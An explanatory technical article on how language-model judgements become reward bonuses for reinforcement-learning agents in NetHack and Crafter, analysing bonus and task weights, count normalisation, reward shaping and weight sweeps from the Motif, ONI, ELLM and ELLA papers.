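# How Reward Weights, Training Length and Annealing Affect Agents Rewarded by Language Models

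## How language-model judgements become a reward for game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game. After each action the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. In most games the reward comes from something easy to count, such as points. In recent years several research groups have added a second reward, computed from the judgements of a large language model. The model is given a short text about what is happening in the game. The agent receives a bonus when the model rates the event as good play, or when the event matches a goal the model has suggested.

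An agent of this kind learns from a mixture of the *task reward*, which the environment gives for the stated task, and the *language-model bonus*. A large bonus may lead the agent to a task reward that it would never reach by chance, but it may also keep the agent busy with events that the model rates highly and the task does not require. Researchers can also train the agent for longer or withdraw the bonus partway through, and the effect of either is hard to predict. Most of the direct evidence comes from two games, NetHack and Crafter, and from a handful of training methods.

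### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Given what the agent has observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

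Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than 0.01 per cent. Discounting therefore favours rewards that arrive soon, so a small bonus every few dozen steps can outweigh a much larger task reward at the end of a long game.

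A reward is dense when the agent receives it often and sparse when most actions bring nothing. As Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else states the goal exactly and is easy to design, but the training algorithm learns nothing from the long stretches in which every action earns 0. An older remedy is to add a bonus for novelty, so that the agent keeps moving into unfamiliar situations. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, object that much of what is new is useless. The leaves of a tree never move exactly the same way twice, for example, so an agent could keep earning the bonus by watching them forever. Language models offer a way around this problem because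 they were trained on a great deal of text about what keys, ladders and monsters do.

Most of the studies train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy, and PPO compares the result of each action with an estimate of how well the agent should have done from that point. It then makes the better-than-expected actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update by giving no further gain in the training objective once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the favoured direction.

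### The two games

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet, and escape with it through five very hard final levels. It generates new levels for each playthrough, so memorising a route does not help. Successful expert games last tens of thousands of turns. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) connected the original game to the standard tools of reinforcement learning without changing its rules.

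A language-model bonus in NetHack can use the line of text at the top of the screen, which shows messages such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that a message appears on about 10 to 20 per cent of screens. A language model can judge these messages without reading the map or knowing the controls.

Küttler and colleagues also defined a set of tasks, each with its own reward. Three of them recur in the work on language-model bonuses. Motif, the method that gave its name to the paper by Klissarov and colleagues, uses them with smaller rewards:

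| Task | What the agent must do | Original reward | Reward in Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Raise the in-game score | Increase in score since the last step | The same |
| Staircase | Find the stairs down to the next level | 100 | 50 for entering level 2 (variants: level 3 or level 4) |
| Oracle | Find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels five and nine | 1,000 | 50 |

The score task has a fairly dense reward, which early in the game comes mainly from killing monsters and going down levels. The staircase and Oracle tasks have sparse rewards, and the Oracle task is much harder. After a billion steps of training, the baseline agents of Küttler and colleagues reached the staircase in 50 to 91 per cent of episodes, depending on the hero and the training method, but found the Oracle in at most 0.02 per cent. (An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the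 hero dies, the task ends or time runs out.) Agents that received only a novelty bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when every episode used the same dungeon.

A bonus that raises an agent's NetHack score may not have made the agent better at the game. Küttler and colleagues call the score a sensible proxy for progress but point out that expert players can win while keeping their score low. Conversely, *MaestroMotif* (2024), a follow-up to Motif, notes that an agent can reach very high scores by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which still trains agents on the score task, also reports a separate measure of progress through the game.

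Crafter, introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), is a far smaller game, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft designed for quick experiments. The player forages, fends off zombies and skeletons, collects materials and builds tools. There are 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and many of them depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, and so on back to collecting wood. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it unlocks an achievement for the first time in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it recovers.

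Crafter's score is a different quantity from this reward. Let $s_i$ be the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$ at least once. The score is then

$$S = \big[(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})\big]^{1/22}-1$$

This is a geometric mean, and it rises much more when an agent begins to unlock a rare achievement than when it gets slightly better at a common one. Hafner gives the examples of an agent that collects a diamond 1 per cent of the time instead of never, and one that collects wood 95 per cent of the time instead of 90. The change in diamonds raises $1+S$ by about 3.2 per cent and the change in wood raises it by about 0.24 per cent, although the wood adds five times as much to the average reward.

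An agent can therefore increase its reward by mastering easy achievements while its score barely moves. The score also averages over every episode within a budget of one million steps, including the early ones when the agent plays badly, so it measures how fast an agent learns as well as how well it plays in the end. In Hafner's experiments, human experts scored 50.5 per cent, PPO 4.6 and random play 1.6. *CrafterDojo* (2025) still uses the same formula and compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which researchers test image classifiers before trying larger problems. A finding from Crafter deserves about as much weight as one from MNIST.

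### Motif: preferences first, training afterwards

Motif turns a language model's opinions into a reward in three stages, and the language model takes part only in the first.

**Collecting preferences.** Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing NetHack agent on the game score for a billion steps. They saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps in each of ten runs, then drew 500,000 pairs of observations from these episodes. They gave the two messages in each pair to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They prompted the model to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and name the one more likely to bring progress towards the goal of the game. The model could also answer "neither".

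The default prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. In the score task, the bonus and the task reward therefore favour roughly the same behaviour, whatever their relative weight. Klissarov and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt without the hint.

In one sample answer from Klissarov and colleagues, Llama 2 had to choose between "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." It sensibly chose the first, but its explanation was that a staircase suggests a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, although the staircase in the message leads up. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages. The bonus reflects these quirks as well as the model's common sense.

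**Fitting a reward model.** Half a million comparisons do not yet amount to a reward, because the training algorithm needs a number for every message, including messages that appear in none of the pairs. Klissarov and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, $r_\phi$, which reads the characters of a message and outputs one number. They linked these numbers to the preferences with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that observation $o_1$ beats observation $o_2$ is

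$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

If both messages have the same number, the probability is one half. If the first is higher by one point it is about 73 per cent, and by two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities agree with the language model's answers $y$ as well as possible. Write $p$ for the probability above, so that the second message wins with probability $1-p$. The loss for a single pair is then

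$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } y=1 \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if } y=2 \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p) & \text{if } y=\varnothing \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over all the pairs. When the language model chose the first message, the loss falls as the first message's number rises above the second's. When the language model answered "neither" ($\varnothing$), the loss is smallest at a probability of one half, so training pushes the two numbers closer together.

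The formula uses only the differences between message scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The preferences alone therefore don't determine which messages deserve a positive reward and which a negative one. Klissarov and colleagues set the scale by hand, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They also set the lower values to zero and apply *count normalisation*, which shrinks the bonus for a message each time it recurs in an episode.

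**Training the agent.** In the last stage a new agent plays NetHack and learns with PPO from a weighted sum of the two rewards:

$$r = w \cdot r_{\text{bonus}} + v \cdot r_{\text{task}}$$

The *bonus weight* $w$ multiplies the language-model bonus and the *task weight* $v$ multiplies the task reward (the paper writes them as $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$). By default, $w$ is 0.1, while $v$ is 0.1 in the score task and 10 in the sparse tasks. When $v$ is zero, the agent learns from the bonus alone. The training algorithm receives only the sum of the two weighted rewards, so it cannot distinguish the task reward from the bonus. The reward model is not trained further at this stage. If the agent reaches parts of the dungeon that the original dataset hardly covers, the reward model still scores the messages there, and any errors in those scores go uncorrected.

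### ONI: labels during training

Zheng and colleagues point out that Motif needs a varied collection of game messages before training starts. The agents that supplied these messages had themselves learned from a dense reward, the game score, so a method meant for games with sparse rewards depends on having a dense one. Gathering the messages also takes an extra billion steps of play, and labelling them can take several days of GPU time.

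ONI, the system built by Zheng and colleagues, labels messages while the agent trains. A separate server runs a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. ONI sends some of the messages to this server, newest first, and uses the answers in the reward without pausing the game. Over a run of two billion steps, the server labels roughly 810,000 messages, or about 0.04 per cent of what the agent observes. ONI again updates the policy with a form of PPO. Zheng and colleagues write the combined reward as the task reward plus $\beta$ times the bonus, so their $\beta$ is the bonus weight $w$. They scale the task reward by the same factors as Motif, 0.1 for the score task and 10 for the sparse ones.

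They tried three ways of turning the answers into a bonus:

- **Lookup** (their term is retrieval). The language model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and ONI stores the answer in a table. A helpful message earns a bonus of 1. An unhelpful message earns nothing, and neither does one that the model has not labelled yet.
- **Classification.** A small network learns to predict the helpful or unhelpful label from the text, which extends the bonus to messages that resemble the labelled ones. As with lookup, every helpful message earns the same amount, whether the agent has found a few gold coins or a rare artefact.
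- **Ranking.** The language model compares pairs of messages and ONI fits a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss as Motif, except that the data keep growing and the mean and standard deviation keep shifting.

The change of timing also affects comparisons between bonus weights. Motif's finished reward model gives a message the same raw value throughout training. In ONI, that value can change during training. "You find a hidden passage" may earn nothing in the first minutes of a run and a full bonus an hour later, once its label has arrived. A constant $w$ in ONI therefore multiplies a bonus that is still changing.

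### ELLM: suggested goals in Crafter

ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, uses Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, to suggest goals for the agent. At each step, a program gives Codex a sentence or two describing the state of the Crafter world, listing what the agent can see, what it faces and what it carries. For a scene with water, grass and a cow, suitable goals would be to drink the water or attack the cow.

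The agent earns the bonus if it then does one of these things. A second program describes the agent's last action in words, such as "chop tree", and a smaller language model converts this description and each suggested goal into vectors (lists of numbers). If the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is high enough, the agent receives that value as its reward. When several goals match, only the best match counts. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode, which serves a similar purpose to count normalisation.

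Du and colleagues judged 64.9 per cent of Codex's suggestions sensible and achievable. Of the goals that earned the agent a reward, 32.4 per cent went against common sense, such as mining grass. Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can mine stone, and changing the bonus weight cannot correct that omission.

ELLM uses the task reward differently from Motif and ONI. In the first phase, an agent explores Crafter with the bonus as its only reward ($v = 0$). In the second, Du and colleagues train a new agent on a particular task, such as making a wood sword, with the task reward as its only reward ($w = 0$). The new agent sometimes tries an exploratory action instead of the action it currently rates highest, and half of these exploratory actions come from the first agent's policy. Because ELLM never adds the two rewards together, it is more useful for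 deciding when to remove a bonus than how large to make it.

Comparing its results with other work on Crafter also requires care. Du and colleagues replaced the game's all-purpose "do" command with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones such as drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a table. They trained with DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action, instead of PPO. They measured exploration by the average number of achievements per episode, which is closer to Crafter's reward than to its score.

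### Three controls and three outcomes

Researchers can adjust the weights, the length of training and the schedule. The weights matter mainly in relation to each other, so the *weight ratio* $w/v$ is the natural quantity to compare across experiments. Training length is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment, and it ranges from one million in Crafter's standard protocol to two billion in ONI. A schedule changes a weight during training. The usual schedule is *annealing*, which gradually lowers the bonus weight towards zero. ELLM makes a similar change abruptly, by switching from the bonus to the task reward.

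Each control can affect how well the agent does at its task and how human-like its behaviour is. Studies report task performance as a game score, a success rate or a count of achievements. Human-likeness has no standard measure, so it matters what each study counted. Klissarov and colleagues, for instance, recorded how often an agent killed its pet. NetHack players start with a little dog or a kitten that helps in fights, and most people would not harm it without need.

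The remaining outcome is the *shortcut*, behaviour that earns reward while missing the purpose of the task. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. It can arise from the task reward alone, as with the agent that piles up points on the early levels, or from a bonus that the agent can collect without playing well. Klissarov and colleagues also describe *misalignment by composition*, in which the agent behaves acceptably when it optimises either reward alone but misbehaves when it optimises their sum. Their example comes from the oracle task.

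## What the bonus weight controls

Two experiments can use the same bonus weight and still give the language model's judgements very different influence over the agent. The weight $w$ multiplies a number that earlier steps have rescaled, cut off and shrunk. The agent then adds the product to a task reward that has its own size, frequency and delay. The *effective weight* of the bonus is the share of the agent's return that it contributes in practice, and $w$ only partly determines it.

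### From a message to a reward

In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues process the output of the reward model before they apply the weight. They first standardise it:

$$z(m)=\frac{r_\phi(m)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's outputs, so a message with $z=1$ is one standard deviation better than average. They then discard the lower half of the distribution and divide what remains by a power of the message count:

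$$r_{\text{bonus}}(m)=\begin{cases} z(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } z(m)\ge \text{median} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$N(m)$ is 1 when message $m$ first appears in an episode, 2 the second time, and so on. It restarts at 1 in the next episode.

The cut at the median limits what a larger weight can do. Among the messages that Motif's reward model ranks lowest are those that appear when the player kicks a kitten or tries to attack a harmless character. Without the cut, these messages would carry a penalty, and a larger $w$ would increase it. With the cut they are worth zero at any weight. A larger $w$ can discourage such acts only indirectly, by making other events more attractive. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss of meaning because the cut also removes noise from the language model's less reliable judgements. (If the median lies below the mean, messages that fall between the two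 keep a slightly negative value.)

ONI uses the same cubed count and the same task weights as Motif, but Zheng and colleagues chose a different bonus weight for each of its three ways of computing the bonus:

| Method | Bonus for a new message | $w$, score task | $w/v$, score task | $w$, sparse tasks | $w/v$, sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Standardised value, if above the median | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
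| ONI, lookup | 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ONI, classification | 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| ONI, ranking | Standardised value, if above the running mean | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

These coefficients multiply different quantities. In the score task, a message two standard deviations above the mean earns $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ under ranking, the same as every helpful message earns under classification with twice the weight. Even at a ratio of 1, the score can add much more to the reward than the bonus does. An event that adds 20 points to the score earns $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, while a new message with a standardised value of 1 earns 0.1.

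Motif's appendix gives the task weight in the score task as 0.1 in the table of settings, but as 1.0 in the account of how Klissarov and colleagues tuned the rival methods. The training command they released with their code uses 0.1, so Motif's own results very probably used that value too, and the 1.0 may apply only to the rivals. This affects how Motif compares with random network distillation, an established novelty bonus. Its tuned bonus weight was 0.5, five times Motif's, but if its task weight was 1.0, its ratio of bonus weight to task weight was 0.5, half of Motif's.

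### Count normalisation and the looping failure

Suppose a message has a standardised value of 1. With a cubed count, the agent earns 1 for its first appearance, 1/8 for the second, 1/27 for the third, and so on. However often the message returns, the total stays below about 1.2, and the first appearance alone accounts for 83 per cent of that. Smaller exponents allow more:

| Exponent | Total after 10 appearances | After 100 | After 1,000 | Upper limit |
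|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no normalisation) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | None |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 (Motif and ONI) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent in the score task, Motif performed about equally well over a wide range of values but failed at zero, which removes count normalisation. The language model favours attempts to interact with armour and weapons, as a human player would, because these objects make the hero stronger. But the score task does not give the agent the actions it needs to use them, and without count normalisation the agent fell into endless loops of pursuing them. Klissarov and colleagues do not report how often these loops occurred, but they call count normalisation critical for the method to work.

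A lower bonus weight would not have removed the attraction of the loop. Suppose an agent can trigger a message worth 1 every ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Repeating it forever has a discounted value of about 10.5 without normalisation and about 1.2 with the cubed count. Halving $w$ halves the value of the loop and of every other message, so the loop remains just as attractive relative to the rest of the bonus. It becomes less attractive only relative to the task reward, which an untrained agent in a sparse task has never received.

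Zheng and colleagues found a similar failure in a different kind of bonus. To compare ONI with ELLM, the Crafter method, they built a variant for NetHack that needs less computation. It represents each game message and a fixed description of the goal as sums of standard word vectors. The bonus is the cosine of the angle between the two sums, divided by the cubed count. The variant was a strong competitor with the count, but its success rate without it was zero on all three tasks they tried. This does not show that the original ELLM would fail without a count, because it already rewards each goal only once per episode. The variant has no such rule, so removing the count left nothing to discourage repetition.

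The cap of 1.2 applies to each message separately. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have their own counts, as do messages about finding two gold pieces and finding three. In one of ONI's experiments, the agents encountered roughly 70,000 distinct messages over all of training. An agent can therefore keep earning bonuses by triggering new messages, but not by repeating the same one.

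Count normalisation also changes the balance of the two rewards during an episode, even if both weights are constant. Killing the hundredth newt still raises the game score, but the bonus for the message is a millionth of what it was for the first. Late in a long game, the bonus comes almost entirely from messages the agent has not yet seen in that episode.

### One message against one Oracle

In Motif's oracle task, the task weight of 10 raises the reward from 50 to 500. A message with a standardised value of 1 can contribute at most $0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.12$ in an episode, however often it is repeated. Without discounting, one success is therefore worth as much as about 4,200 different messages at that maximum.

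Other settings in the training code could alter these amounts. Both the paper and the released command include a further reward scale of 0.1. If it multiplies the sum of the two rewards, the ratio between them stays the same. If it multiplies only the reward from the game, one success counts for 50 and the ratio falls to about 420. The code could also clip rewards, replacing any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. Neither the command nor the paper's table of settings includes such a limit, but a default elsewhere in the code could impose one. (The two clipping settings in the table restrict PPO's updates, not the rewards.) Clipping would reduce the large reward for finding the Oracle and leave the small bonuses unchanged. The figure of 4,200 is therefore nominal, but finding the Oracle is certainly worth more than one message. Even if the code capped every reward at 1, it would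 be worth at least eight times as much.

PPO compares each action's result with its estimate. Researchers call the difference the action's *advantage*, and many implementations standardise the advantages in each batch of experience. For example, nnx-ppo's *Training parameters*, the documentation of a general-purpose PPO program, describes an option that gives them a mean of zero and a variance of one before each update. With this option, multiplying both weights by ten has almost no effect on the direction of learning, because standardisation divides the factor out.

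Standardisation also affects batches that contain no task reward, which in the oracle task means nearly every batch early in training. The advantages in these batches come from the bonus alone, and standardisation rescales them to the same size whether $w$ is 0.01 or 1. Without standardisation, a smaller $w$ would weaken the bonus's effect relative to the other terms in PPO's objective, such as the one Motif uses to keep the agent's choices somewhat random. Motif's published settings do not list standardisation, so it is unclear how strongly $w$ affects learning before the first success.

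### Distance and probability

Discounting can make a new message worth more to the agent than a distant Oracle. Motif's table of settings does not give a discount factor, so suppose again that it is 0.99. A success 100 steps away is then worth 183, a success 500 steps away about 3.3, and a success 1,000 steps away 0.02. A new message available immediately is worth 0.1. The two are equal when the Oracle is about 850 steps away, or about 8,500 steps if the discount factor is 0.999. The bonus therefore dominates the agent's choices far from the Oracle, even though the printed weights favour the task a hundredfold, and the task reward matters more as the agent gets closer.

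The average task reward also depends on how often the agent succeeds. At the 0.02 per cent success rate of Küttler and colleagues' best baseline, a reward of 500 contributes an average of $500 \times 0.0002 = 0.1$ per episode, as much as the first appearance of one good message. At a 10 per cent success rate, it contributes 50. The effective weight of the bonus therefore falls as the agent improves at the task, even if $w$ and $v$ stay the same.

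This is useful when the bonus leads the agent towards the task, because the bonus guides it early in training and has less influence later. It also means that an experimenter cannot read the effective weight from a configuration file. A better measure would be the discounted total of each weighted reward, recorded at several points in training.

### Why behaviour can change abruptly

A small change in the weight ratio can leave an agent's best policy exactly as it was or replace it with a very different one. Consider two policies, A and B:

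| | Task return | Bonus return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 |
| Policy B | 8 | 6 |

These are the totals before weighting, but after discounting and count normalisation. The agent prefers B when

$$8v+6w > 10v+2w$$

This simplifies to $4w > 2v$, or $w/v > 0.5$. In general, if A has the higher task return $T$ and B the higher bonus return $B$, the switch point is

$$\frac{w}{v}=\frac{T_A-T_B}{B_B-B_A}$$

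With $v=1$ and $w=0.49$, policy A is worth 10.98 and policy B 10.94. With $w=0.51$, A is worth 11.02 and B 11.06. The totals barely change, but B is now the better policy, and its task return is 20 per cent lower than A's and its bonus return three times as high. Between 0 and 0.49, the experimenter can raise the weight many times over and A remains the better policy.

An intermediate ratio does not necessarily produce a compromise between A and B. A third policy with a task return of 9.5 and a bonus return of 4 would be the best of the three for ratios from 0.25 to 0.75. If its task return were 8.5 instead, A or B would beat it at every ratio. An agent can therefore be capable of some moderate kinds of behaviour that no choice of weights will produce.

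In real training, the switch is less clear. PPO improves a policy in small steps, so an agent that has learned A may stay with it after B has become slightly better. Near the switch point the totals are almost equal, and which policy a run finds can depend on chance. If half the runs end with A and half with B, their average looks like a compromise that no agent has adopted, so the switch is visible only when the runs are examined individually.

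The same algebra has a surprising consequence for task scores. Let policy 1 be the best policy at a ratio $\rho_1$ and policy 2 the best at a higher ratio $\rho_2$. Then

$$T_1+\rho_1B_1\ \ge\ T_2+\rho_1B_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_2+\rho_2B_2\ \ge\ T_1+\rho_2B_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\rho_2-\rho_1)(B_2-B_1)\ge 0$, so $B_2$ is at least as large as $B_1$. The first inequality then implies that $T_2$ is no larger than $T_1$. Raising the bonus weight can therefore never increase the task return of an agent that always finds the best policy. Klissarov and colleagues did obtain higher game scores by adding a bonus, which is possible only because agents trained on the score alone had not found the best policy for the score. The bonus helped them learn, and any benefit of a larger weight must come from this effect.

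### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers can also design a bonus so that the best policy does not depend on its weight. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, draw on a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 about *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

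$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent earns a bonus for reaching a more promising state and pays it back on leaving. Ignore discounting for a moment, and say that an agent passes through states with potentials 0, 3 and 5 before the episode ends in a state with potential 0. Its bonuses are 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. With discounting, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way:

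$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, the total bonus reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. At any given weight, whether 0.1 or 1,000, the bonus therefore changes the value of every policy from that starting state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The weight can still make learning faster or slower.

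Klissarov and colleagues compare Motif's bonus to an estimate of future success because it rewards events, such as opening a door, that tend to lead to discoveries. In this respect the bonus resembles a potential, but Motif adds the value of each message to the reward and never subtracts it later, so the guarantee does not apply. Using the value of the current message as the potential would not help much, because most screens show no message. The agent would receive a bonus when "The door opens." appeared and lose it on the next step, when the text disappeared. A useful potential has to describe lasting progress, such as the number of rooms the agent has explored.

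ELLA removes the bonus in a different way. It trains agents to follow instructions in small grid worlds, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". One trained classifier recognises when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and another predicts whether that instruction is relevant to the main one. The agent receives a bonus $\lambda$ when it completes a simpler instruction that is predicted to be relevant. These classifiers are not language models of the kind used in Motif, so ELLA is evidence about how to design a bonus, not about how well a language model judges.

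Mirchandani and colleagues were concerned about an older experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle went round and round its goal to collect extra reward. To prevent such loops, they let each simple instruction earn $\lambda$ at most once per episode. If the agent completes the main task, at step $N$, they also subtract all of its bonuses from the final reward:

$$r'_N=r_N-\lambda\sum_{t\in S}\gamma^{\,t-N}$$

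$S$ is the set of steps at which the agent earned a bonus. Because $t$ is smaller than $N$, the factor $\gamma^{t-N}$ is greater than 1, which compensates for the discounting of the final reward. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.25, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the agent earns bonuses at steps 10 and 40 before it succeeds at step 100, the amount subtracted is about 1.07, although the bonuses add up to only 0.5. After the subtraction, the episode's discounted return is the same as it would have been without any bonus.

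An agent that fails keeps its bonuses. Subtracting them there too would also preserve the best policy, but every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and Mirchandani and colleagues feared that the agent would learn more slowly. They instead limit the size of the bonus so that no failure can be worth more than a success:

$$\lambda<\frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|\mathcal{G}_\ell|}$$

$H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and $|\mathcal{G}_\ell|$ is the number of simple instructions. In one of the environments Mirchandani and colleagues used, these are 128, 2 and 36, so with a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.015. The limit can be higher if more is known about the task. If the best policy always finished within 20 steps and an episode offered only five of the simple instructions, the limit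 would be about 2.8. They found that larger values within the permitted range could speed up learning. ELLA learned faster than plain PPO in four of six environments, with a marginal gain in a fifth and none in the sixth, but they ran each method only three times per environment.

This approach would be difficult to transfer to NetHack. The score task has no moment of success at which to subtract the bonus. The oracle task has one, but its episodes can last thousands of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 5,000 steps, even a reward of 500 makes the numerator of ELLA's limit only about $10^{-19}$, which leaves no usable bonus. ELLA and potential-based shaping also preserve the best policy for the task reward as written, so they would not remove a shortcut that the reward already contains, such as the one in the oracle task.

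## How the balance of weights changes task score

A larger bonus weight can raise an agent's task score only by helping it learn, and too large a weight can lead the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the task. Researchers look for a good value with a *sweep*, in which they train agents with different values of one weight and keep the other settings fixed.

Motif and ONI have both been tested with different reward weights in NetHack. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with simulated robot arms, where the bonus comes from a model that compares camera images with a written instruction.

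| Sweep | Weight varied | Weight held fixed | Tasks | Runs in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | Task weight $v$ | $w=0.1$ | NetHack score | 10 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Bonus weight $w$ | $v=0.1$ (score), $v=10$ (sparse tasks) | NetHack score and sparse tasks | 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Bonus weight $w$ | $v=1$ | Opening a drawer, pressing a button | 5 |

The numbers of runs belong to each paper's main comparisons, and the sweeps may rest on fewer.

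### Motif: a fixed bonus and a growing task reward

In the sweep by Klissarov and colleagues, agents scored highest when the task weight was around 0.1, the same as the bonus weight. As the task weight rose further, the score tended to fall, and eventually it was no higher than that of agents trained on the score alone.

This result would follow if a higher task weight diluted the bonus. At a task weight of 10, an event that adds 20 points to the score gives the agent a reward of 200, while a good new message still gives about 0.1, so the agent learns almost as if the bonus did not exist. The decline also confirms that the bonus works by helping the agent learn.

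Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether a larger bonus weight $w$ improves the score. They raised $v$ from 0.1 while keeping $w$ at 0.1, which lowered the ratio $w/v$ from 1 towards 0, so the decline shows what happens when the bonus has too little influence. Raising $w$ instead would take the ratio above 1, where the bonus might have too much influence.

The two experiments also differ in the overall size of the reward, even where their ratios are the same:

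| | $w$ | $v$ | $w/v$ | New message worth 1 | Event worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the task weight | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Lower the bonus weight | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2 |

Both agents have the same best policy, but the first receives rewards 100 times as large, which can affect training. PPO relies on an estimate of future reward, and Motif's settings include a clip value of 1.0, which in common versions of PPO limits how far that estimate can move in one update. When rewards are in the hundreds, the estimate may take much longer to become accurate. Part of the fall in score at high task weights could therefore come from the size of the rewards. Dilution is still the simpler explanation, since the scores levelled off at about what agents without a bonus had reached.

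Klissarov and colleagues did vary the bonus weight for the three methods they compared with Motif, all of which reward novelty without using a language model. With the task weight fixed, they tried six bonus weights from 0.001 to 10 for random network distillation, and six from 0.0001 to 10 for both NovelD and E3B. Even with the best of these weights, none of the three significantly improved on agents trained on the score alone. A version of Motif that gave every message the same value of 1 also performed worse than the original. These results suggest that choosing the weight well cannot make up for a bonus that rewards the wrong events.

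### The bonus without the score

Setting $v$ to zero leaves the bonus as the only reward. Over ten runs, Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained this way achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score alone. Agents that received both rewards did best. Starting from equal weights, removing the score from the reward therefore reduced performance less than removing the bonus.

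Going down a level brings points and a new supply of gold, so the score-only agents descended quickly and failed because they met monsters they were too weak to fight. The bonus-only agents killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. With both rewards, the agents learned to fight and then used that skill to go deeper, where they died sooner but scored higher.

The bonus in this experiment was not independent of the score, however, because the default prompt contained a hint and the messages came from agents trained on the score. Klissarov and colleagues checked both influences. Without the hint, bonus-only agents still performed well, although the hint improved their scores considerably. In a separate test with both rewards, they discarded every pair of messages in which either came from an episode that scored above a set limit. They tried limits from 1,300 down to 400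 and reported that Motif was robust to the change. Neither check removes the connection entirely, since a language model rates killing monsters and finding gold as good play, and both also earn points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, using ONI, but measured their experience level, depth, gold and number of places explored instead of their score. ONI's classification variant beat Motif on three of these four measures. This confirms that agents can make progress with only a language-model bonus, but the researchers did not test whether such agents score higher than those trained on the score itself.

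In the sparse tasks, agents that had to reach the third or fourth dungeon level never succeeded with the task reward alone. They made significant progress with Motif's bonus alone, and more with both rewards. In the easiest task, finding the first staircase down, Motif learned faster than random network distillation but had a lower success rate at the end of training. The bonus may have kept distracting agents that already knew how to find the stairs, but Klissarov and colleagues did not test this by varying the weights in this task.

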